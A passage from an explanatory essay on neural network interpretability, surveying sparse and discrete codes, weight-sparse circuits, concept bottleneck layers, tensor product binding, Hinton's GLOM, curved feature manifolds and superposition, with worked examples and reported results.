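A test similar to the one in *SAEBench* used automatic descriptions of 100 of these neurons to predict when they would fire. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and 50 per cent for guessing. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons scored only 66.7 per cent, so the gain comes from sparsity, not extra width.

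Because Korznikov and colleagues knew which eight vectors each MLP had added together, they could also use this model to test standard interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output recovered the true vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the MLP's input, reached 0.71. A network can therefore contain a readable code that is hard to recover after training.

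Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, used sparse codes in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, storing a large dictionary for every layer takes too much memory, so they calculate each direction from its number in the dictionary. Each coordinate checks some of the number's binary digits and is positive if it finds an even number of ones, and negative otherwise. Suppose four coordinates check the first digit, the second digit, the first and third, and all three:

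- entry 5 is 101 in binary, which gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5);
- entry 6 is 110 in binary, which gives (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

The dot product is 0, so the two directions are perpendicular. In the real models, the choice of digits guarantees that no two directions have a cosine above about 0.06. Training can't change the directions, so the rest of the network has to learn what to use each one for.

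The encoder searches this dictionary as a tree and scores an entry only if its parent is active. The tree makes the search faster, but the researchers chose its links partly at random before training, so a child isn't necessarily more specific than its parent.

Every MLP receives only what passes through the sparse code, so information can't reach it by hidden paths as it could in the language models with codebooks. On all three tasks tested, changing a model's answer took fewer edits than with autoencoders. The codes also showed almost no absorption. This may be partly due to the design, since a "dog" entry can't turn towards the "animal" direction if both are fixed, but later layers could still learn to treat "dog" as including "animal".

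The codes scored 0.80 on automatic descriptions, below the autoencoders' 0.86 and 0.89. But Mack and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders for untrained transformers scored nearly as well as those for trained ones, so a high score doesn't show that a unit does anything important. The same caution applies to the neurons in the story model.

### A few connections

Even if every unit has a clear meaning, thousands of connections between units can make the computation unreadable. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. They also made the activations mildly sparse, keeping one in four.

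Limiting the number of connections encourages single coordinates to be meaningful. An ordinary transformer lacks this pressure because its embeddings can be rotated freely. Suppose a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, with weights (1, 0). If we rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees, the neuron needs weights of (0.71, 0.71) to compute the same thing. It then needs two connections instead of one, so the limit favours the original axes.

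The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well, with every other unit frozen at its average activation. They call this set a circuit and measured its size by counting the connections within it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

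One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type.

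The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which led to the prediction that a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model fails on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. However, they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions.

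### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. But the circuit search could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which "when" follows a clause about a girl and "is" follows a clause about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 units for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

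In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", to match the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name works equally well. It often found a circuit that followed this wrong rule. The full model must have been doing something else, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender.

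Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori's version also set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which may have worsened the problem. But the criticism is serious for any result based on circuit size. This includes Korznikov and colleagues' finding that a median of 12 neurons could reproduce one of their model's predictions, since they also set the other neurons to zero.

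In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to predict those places. For one weight, the program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". To test the program on new text, they restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. The program passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent.

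By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest count, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation of this kind. The figures could be too low because the programs mostly checked a few neighbouring tokens and couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even for the weights that passed, the explanations cover only when each weight matters, not what it computes.

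### Naming the codes in advance

None of these codes has a name. A concept bottleneck solves this with a layer trained to predict concepts that people or other models have already labelled. The model then bases its answer on those concepts.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. A language model tagged millions of passages, and the researchers grouped nearly 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. The concept layer sits between the transformer and its output, so the score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the model's output.

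The researchers tested 100 concepts by showing nine people the words most strongly associated with each. People found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and judged 17 per cent incoherent. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, automatically generated names fitted the words about as well as names written by people. The study tests the labels on the training text, but it does not test what Steerling uses its concept layer for.

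A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several studies of image classifiers in which concept layers passed on information other than the intended concepts. For example, a layer could give "striped" a value of 0.80 for zebras and 0.81 for tigers, and the classifier could learn to tell them apart by that difference. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, which gives discrete codes an advantage over sparse codes with continuous strengths.

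Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. But the layers below are still transformer layers, so the exact sum shows which concepts led to a token but not how the model arrived at them.

### The price of readable codes

The studies measured cost in different ways:

| Constraint | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Eight codes per attention head (Tamkin and colleagues) | A model with 410 million parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with 160 million |
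| Eight active neurons per MLP (Korznikov and colleagues) | Eight times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |
| Sparse codes with fixed directions (Mack and colleagues) | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, in training and in use |
| A layer of named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | A small loss that doesn't grow with scale, plus labels for over a trillion tokens |

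The concept layer requires the least computation, but it constrains only the last step before the output. Steerling came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from it in many other ways, so comparing smaller models trained with and without the layer gives better evidence of its effect on performance.

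Sparse weights constrain the whole network and have the largest downside. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends them as a simple way to guarantee that few features interact, but calls the downside "terrible". Making the models wider improves the trade-off between readability and performance. In November 2026, though, Barez and colleagues still considered it difficult to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

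In language models, these constraints made individual units easier to interpret, with drawbacks that ranged from modest to prohibitive. But the units form a flat list, or a tree whose links have no intended meaning. A reader can learn that a code for football is active on most of a passage, but not which words form a phrase or which phrases belong to the same clause.

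## Does clear structure conflict with distributed representation?

Discrete and sparse codes make units easier to interpret by limiting how much they share, but sharing may be why neural networks work so well. If a network generalises because related things have overlapping patterns, and fits more knowledge into its embeddings by packing many features together, then a code that people can read item by item gives up both advantages. In that case, the sharing that makes the most capable models work would also make them hard to read. Hinton helped write the classic case for shared units in 1986, and later designed GLOM to keep their benefits while adding a structure that people could see.

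### What a network gains from overlap

Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. People who learn this will probably think it more likely that gorillas like onions too, and a network with overlapping patterns makes the same inference automatically. Suppose one unit is active for every ape, and each species also has its own unit. The network scores how much an ape likes onions by adding the weights from the units active for that ape, and all the weights start at zero. To give chimpanzees a score of 1, training raises the weights from both of their active units to 0.5. Gorillas share one of those units, so their score rises to 0.5.

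If the network then learns that gibbons don't like onions, and is trained on both facts until it gets them right, the score for gorillas falls to 0.33. Learning the same about orangutans lowers it to 0.25. The network gradually ties the fact less to apes in general and more to chimpanzees in particular. If each species had only its own unit, the score for gorillas would have stayed at 0 throughout.

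Overlap between the patterns for unrelated items is harmful, and Hinton and colleagues call its effects interference. Perpendicular patterns would prevent interference, but also the generalisation that overlap makes possible.

Sharing also spreads each memory over many connections. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, then added noise to its connections, which cut its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also got much better at the ones they had left out. The words were unrelated, but every connection helped to store all of them, so retraining on some words also repaired the connections for the rest. This helps the network recover from damage, but it makes the memory of any one word hard for a researcher to find.

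### Parts that have meanings of their own

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks like these lack something essential to thought. They start from the fact that a speaker of English who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of the sentences. They call this systematicity, and explain it by supposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

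A representation has constituents, in their sense, only if its parts also represent something. The written expression "A & B" has "A" as a constituent because it contains an "A" that means the same as it does elsewhere. They stress that a distributed code can have many parts without having any constituents. For example, a pattern over 1,000 units might stand for a whole sentence about John without any part of the pattern standing for John.

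Adding the patterns for John and the girl doesn't represent who loves whom, because the sum is the same either way. Hinton and colleagues had already suggested that the network first combine each part's identity with its role, making a new pattern for "John as the one who loves", and then add these combined patterns. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, cite several such attempts to build structured representations in networks and conclude that structure can't be the main point of disagreement.

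### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents a general method, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method uses a vector for each role and for each filler that occupies a role. It binds a filler to a role by taking the tensor product (⊗) of their vectors, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The sum of these tensor products represents the whole structure.

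Leave out the verb, and suppose the fillers and roles have these vectors:

John = (1, 2), girl = (3, 1), lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1).

In "John loves the girl", John ⊗ lover is (1, 1, 2, 2) and girl ⊗ loved is (3, −3, 1, −1). The table compares their sum with a plain sum of the two fillers:

| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the fillers | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
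| Sum of filler ⊗ role | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

We can find the lover by taking the dot product of each half of the vector with the lover's role, (1, 1), and dividing by 2. For the first sentence, this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is exactly John's vector, (1, 2). The same steps with (1, −1) give (3, 1), the girl's vector.

The role vectors here are perpendicular, but Smolensky shows that fillers can also be recovered exactly from overlapping roles if no role is a weighted sum of the others. When a structure has too many roles for this to hold, recovery gets gradually worse as more are added. Deep structures take a lot of space, however. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to a role of 4 takes 400 numbers, and binding the result to another role of 4 takes 1,600.

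A fully distributed code can therefore have constituents that a network can extract. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that constituents must also cause the system's behaviour, and no part of (4, −2, 3, 1) is John. A later layer could extract John with a single matrix, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

The example is less encouraging for a person trying to read the code, because a vector can have constituents that people can't see. Without the role vectors, a person can't learn anything about John from (4, −2, 3, 1), and a trained network doesn't come with a list of its roles.

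*Connectionism and the language of thought* also sets out and rejects a dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed for their opponents. On their argument, networks that only associate unstructured items can't explain much of thought, while networks with structured representations merely implement a symbolic system and so add nothing new to our understanding of thinking. Mere implementation would make interpretability much easier, because people could ignore the units and read the symbols. Smolensky's view is less convenient, because he thinks that symbolic structures are real patterns in a continuous system but that rules for manipulating symbols only approximate how the system processes them.

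### Why GLOM keeps its vectors entangled

By 2021, Hinton wanted visible structure, but he still had reasons not to give each unit a simple meaning. One is that a part often leaves several combinations open. Hinton gives the example of a diagonal line, which could be the side of a tilted square or of an upright diamond. Suppose one group of units represents the shape and another the tilt. Each group can only report that its two options are equally likely:

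| Possible whole | What the line suggests (%) | Separate units for shape and tilt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted square | 50 | 25 |
| Upright diamond | 50 | 25 |
| Upright square | 0 | 25 |
| Diamond tilted by 45 degrees | 0 | 25 |

The separate code assigns half the probability to wholes that have no diagonal sides. Units that respond to combinations of shape and tilt avoid this mistake, but each is harder to label.

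Hinton's other reason is that GLOM has to combine predictions with different degrees of certainty. In his illustration, each unit has a preferred value, such as a position for a nose. An active unit adds a parabola to the log probability, with its peak at the preferred value. The more active the unit, the taller and sharper the parabola.

Suppose one unit prefers position 0 and another prefers position 10. If their activities are *a* and *b*, the logarithm of the probability of position x is, apart from a constant,

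−½ [a x² + b (x − 10)²].

This describes a normal distribution with mean 10b/(a + b) and variance 1/(a + b). The ratio of the activities sets the position, and their total sets how certain it is. Two sources might combine like this:

| | Unit that prefers 0 | Unit that prefers 10 | Mean position | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the nostril | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Prediction from the face | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
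| Sum of the two | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, which is the right way to combine independent sources. The result is closer to the more certain prediction. GLOM's sources all depend on the same image, though, so adding their log probabilities would make the result overconfident. Hinton therefore averages them, which gives the same mean as adding but leaves more uncertainty. This helps to justify GLOM's simple update, since averaging vectors in such a code is a sensible way to combine evidence.

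The unit that prefers position 10 is active in all four rows, although neither source puts the nose near 10. A researcher who labelled the unit "nose at position 10" would misread every row.

Parabolas always add up to another parabola, so this version can represent only one best guess. To represent alternatives such as the square and the diamond, Hinton suggests bumps that flatten out far from their centres, so that a group of units can describe one possibility without affecting the others. He offers both codes to show that networks can represent uncertainty, and expects a trained network to find its own.

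### Structure between locations

A code of this kind works only if its units represent one thing at a time. If two noses, one at 0 and one at 10, shared the same pair of units, the units would be equally active, which would represent a single nose at 5. GLOM avoids this because each location has its own units at each level and can belong to only one part at that level.

Hinton's compromise puts the readable structure between locations and leaves the vector at each location distributed. The division into locations also makes the distributed code possible, because broadly tuned units can then overlap without mixing up different objects.

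In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), Smolensky calls a scheme semi-local if fillers have distributed patterns but each role has its own set of units. GLOM fits this description, with a location and level as the role. Smolensky lists two drawbacks of such schemes. The first is that the number of roles is fixed, as the number of levels is in GLOM. The second is that similar things get similar patterns only if they occupy the same role, which GLOM partly avoids by using the same networks at every location. Hinton also considered sharing networks across levels, which would give a face consistent vectors as a whole object and as a part of a larger one. He thought this could work for vision but not for the lower levels of language, where phonemes and words have very different properties.

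### When categories cross

The compromise suits parts and wholes better than categories, because categories such as canines and pets can overlap. If a tree groups dogs with wolves as canines, cats join both at the same higher node, so the tree can't show that cats have more in common with dogs than with wolves. Grouping dogs with cats instead creates the same problem for wolves.

The problem doesn't arise in Hinton and colleagues' distributed code, because any set of shared features can define a type. Ten animals can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, but a single tree can include at most nine. Some of the 1,013 groups will be useless, but there is no reason to limit a network to nine that fit in one tree. The groups can also support conflicting conclusions about a dog, and Hinton points out that networks, unlike logic, can weigh conflicting evidence.

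Part-whole and type hierarchies can also cross. A hooked beak is part of a bird, but it also helps identify the type of bird. Hinton's scheme can handle this because each part-whole level has its own groups of units for general and specific types. GLOM avoids a conflict over categories largely by leaving them in the part of the code that people can't easily read.

A sparse autoencoder with a built-in tree tries to show categories, but categories can overlap. If each latent has one parent, "dog" has to go under either "canine" or "pet". Allowing both parents would be more faithful, but the structure would lose the simplicity that makes trees attractive.

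### Features that form curves

Trees and lists of latents both assume that concepts are separate items. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports features that don't fit this assumption. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months.

A circle needs two coordinates, so it could be two ordinary features that happen to appear together. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. The coordinates of a circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two options for the other, and they usually occur together. Real features only approximately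 meet these conditions, so the researchers measured how close each one came.

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from using two latents to describe a position on a circle, so it tends to learn many latents that point to different places around the circle. Someone inspecting these latents one at a time might find one for Monday and another for Tuesday, but no sign that Sunday is next to Monday. The researchers grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed embeddings from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

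The order of the days matters because models can use it for arithmetic. Seven days spaced equally on a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so a model can find the day two days after Saturday by turning about 103 degrees, past Sunday to Monday. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that both models use their circles for this kind of arithmetic.

Later work has found other shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared possible shapes for time-related features and found circles, lines and clusters, of which only the clusters resemble islands. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution, which is close to the uncertainty that concerned Hinton. It describes the representations as curved and explores whether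 the mean and spread make separate, additive contributions.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a language model counts characters in order to break lines of text. The counts lie along a rippled curve in a few dimensions. This curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would take up too many dimensions.

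A count that changes at every token can't form an island of shared vectors, but this doesn't rule out Hinton's idea. Every token on a line could share one description of the line, and a network could compute the count from that description and the token's position, as in his example of pixels that get steadily brighter. However, the result shows that an ordinary model can store a gradually changing quantity without shared vectors, so someone looking only for islands would miss the quantity.

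Some features may still have simple directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says the strong claim that all features have them is "almost certainly false", but accepts that single directions approximate many of them well. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that an embedding is a sum of points, one from each of many nearly perpendicular shapes, and that only some of those shapes are straight lines. On this description, an embedding still breaks down into parts, but a reader has to know the shape each part comes from.

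### Does superposition make larger models better?

Overlap could also explain why larger models predict text better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress many features into *m* dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusted the length of each feature's vector. One setting shrank the vectors, so the network kept only the most frequent features. Another pushed every vector towards a length of 1, so the network kept all the features, with overlapping vectors.

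With little superposition, the error came mainly from features that the network had left out, and how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the error came mainly from interference. The squared overlap between two nearly perpendicular vectors is typically about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved the error for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower errors.

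Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the vectors that the models use to predict tokens. The squared overlaps were roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/m^0.91, so doubling the width cuts it by about 47 per cent.

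This agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't show that superposition causes the improvement in language models. Tokens are only the most visible features, and wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues didn't train the same language model with different amounts of superposition. The features in their small networks occurred independently, unlike those in real text. The researchers also say they haven't solved their model mathematically or explained why language models have so much superposition.

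If they are right, though, their advice conflicts with much of the work on readable codes. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas sparse weights and discrete codes restrict how features share space. The large loss in performance from those codes is what one would expect if sharing is valuable.

GLOM's islands avoid this problem because they make vectors at different locations alike without limiting what each vector can hold. Dividing an embedding into five levels does limit each level to a fifth of the dimensions, so the squared overlap between two features at the same level is five times as large. But each feature overlaps with only a fifth as many others, so the total interference stays the same if features divide evenly among the levels. If one level needs much more room than the rest, it can't use their spare dimensions.

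Features stored in superposition can still be readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if a linear readout has to recover each one. It is still hard for people to find the right readouts among so many.

### Where would readable structure come from?

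Distributed codes therefore don't rule out readable structure, at least between locations. Researchers still disagree about whether people need to build it in.

Li and colleagues argue that vision transformers learn to group patches by object without any mechanism designed for it. Engels and colleagues similarly found their circles in ordinary models, once they searched for features with more than one dimension. If structure like this is common, researchers mainly need better tools. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* supports this view, since it found unusually clear representations in a task that comes naturally to language models. It also suggests using hierarchical descriptions to make interpretation less work. Smolensky argued in 1990 that even if a network learns its own way to represent sentences, people still have to work out what it has learned, and that watching the units isn't enough.

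The weakness of this position is that the tools have mostly found structure researchers already knew about. Everyone knows the order of the days, and the object probes learned from outlines people had drawn. Those probes also worked better when they compared pairs of patches than when they assigned each patch an identity, so even the successful ones don't produce a list of objects. When a method fails to find parts, defenders of the position can always blame the method and keep believing the parts exist.

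Hinton accepts that ordinary networks can parse, and he cites earlier ones that produced parse trees when their task required it. But he prefers to train the structure in, using separate levels and regularisers, so that the parse also takes a form people can find. Fodor and Pylyshyn were stricter and demanded a system whose operations depend on the constituents themselves.

Building structure into models has so far brought few gains in performance. Models answered questions better with ungrouped patches than with slots, and the more restrictive codes for language models needed far more computation. But both results come from designs that limit how much information gets through. A term in the training objective that rewards agreement is a milder constraint, and nobody has measured how it would affect performance or computation in a large model. If grouping emerges without such a term, the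 term might need to do little more than make the grouping visible.

A more pessimistic view is that hierarchies are a human convenience and capable models will not be organized that way. None of the researchers discussed here defends this view outright, but several make claims that support it. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 1986 that higher-level constructs, such as the schemas psychologists use to describe familiar situations, only approximate what a distributed network does. Liu and colleagues recommend more superposition to improve performance, though they make no claim about hierarchy. Even Hinton's argument for GLOM begins with evidence that people parse scenes into parts, and he presents parse trees as necessary for networks that understand images as people do, so a network built for another purpose might not need them.

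Training on text that people wrote, however, pushes language models to learn human structure. The seven-day week is a human convention, and Mistral 7B represents it as a circle and calculates with it. Sentences also have subjects and objects, and a model that confused "John loves the girl" with "the girl loves John" would predict text badly. But a model could distinguish the two with a code that looks nothing like a tree, so this argument supports structure more than it supports readable structure.

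Smolensky's middle position seems the most reasonable for language. He thought symbolic descriptions were often useful and worth taking seriously, even though the underlying process doesn't follow them exactly. A parse that is right about most phrases can help someone understand a model's answer if they know which kinds of phrase it tends to get wrong.
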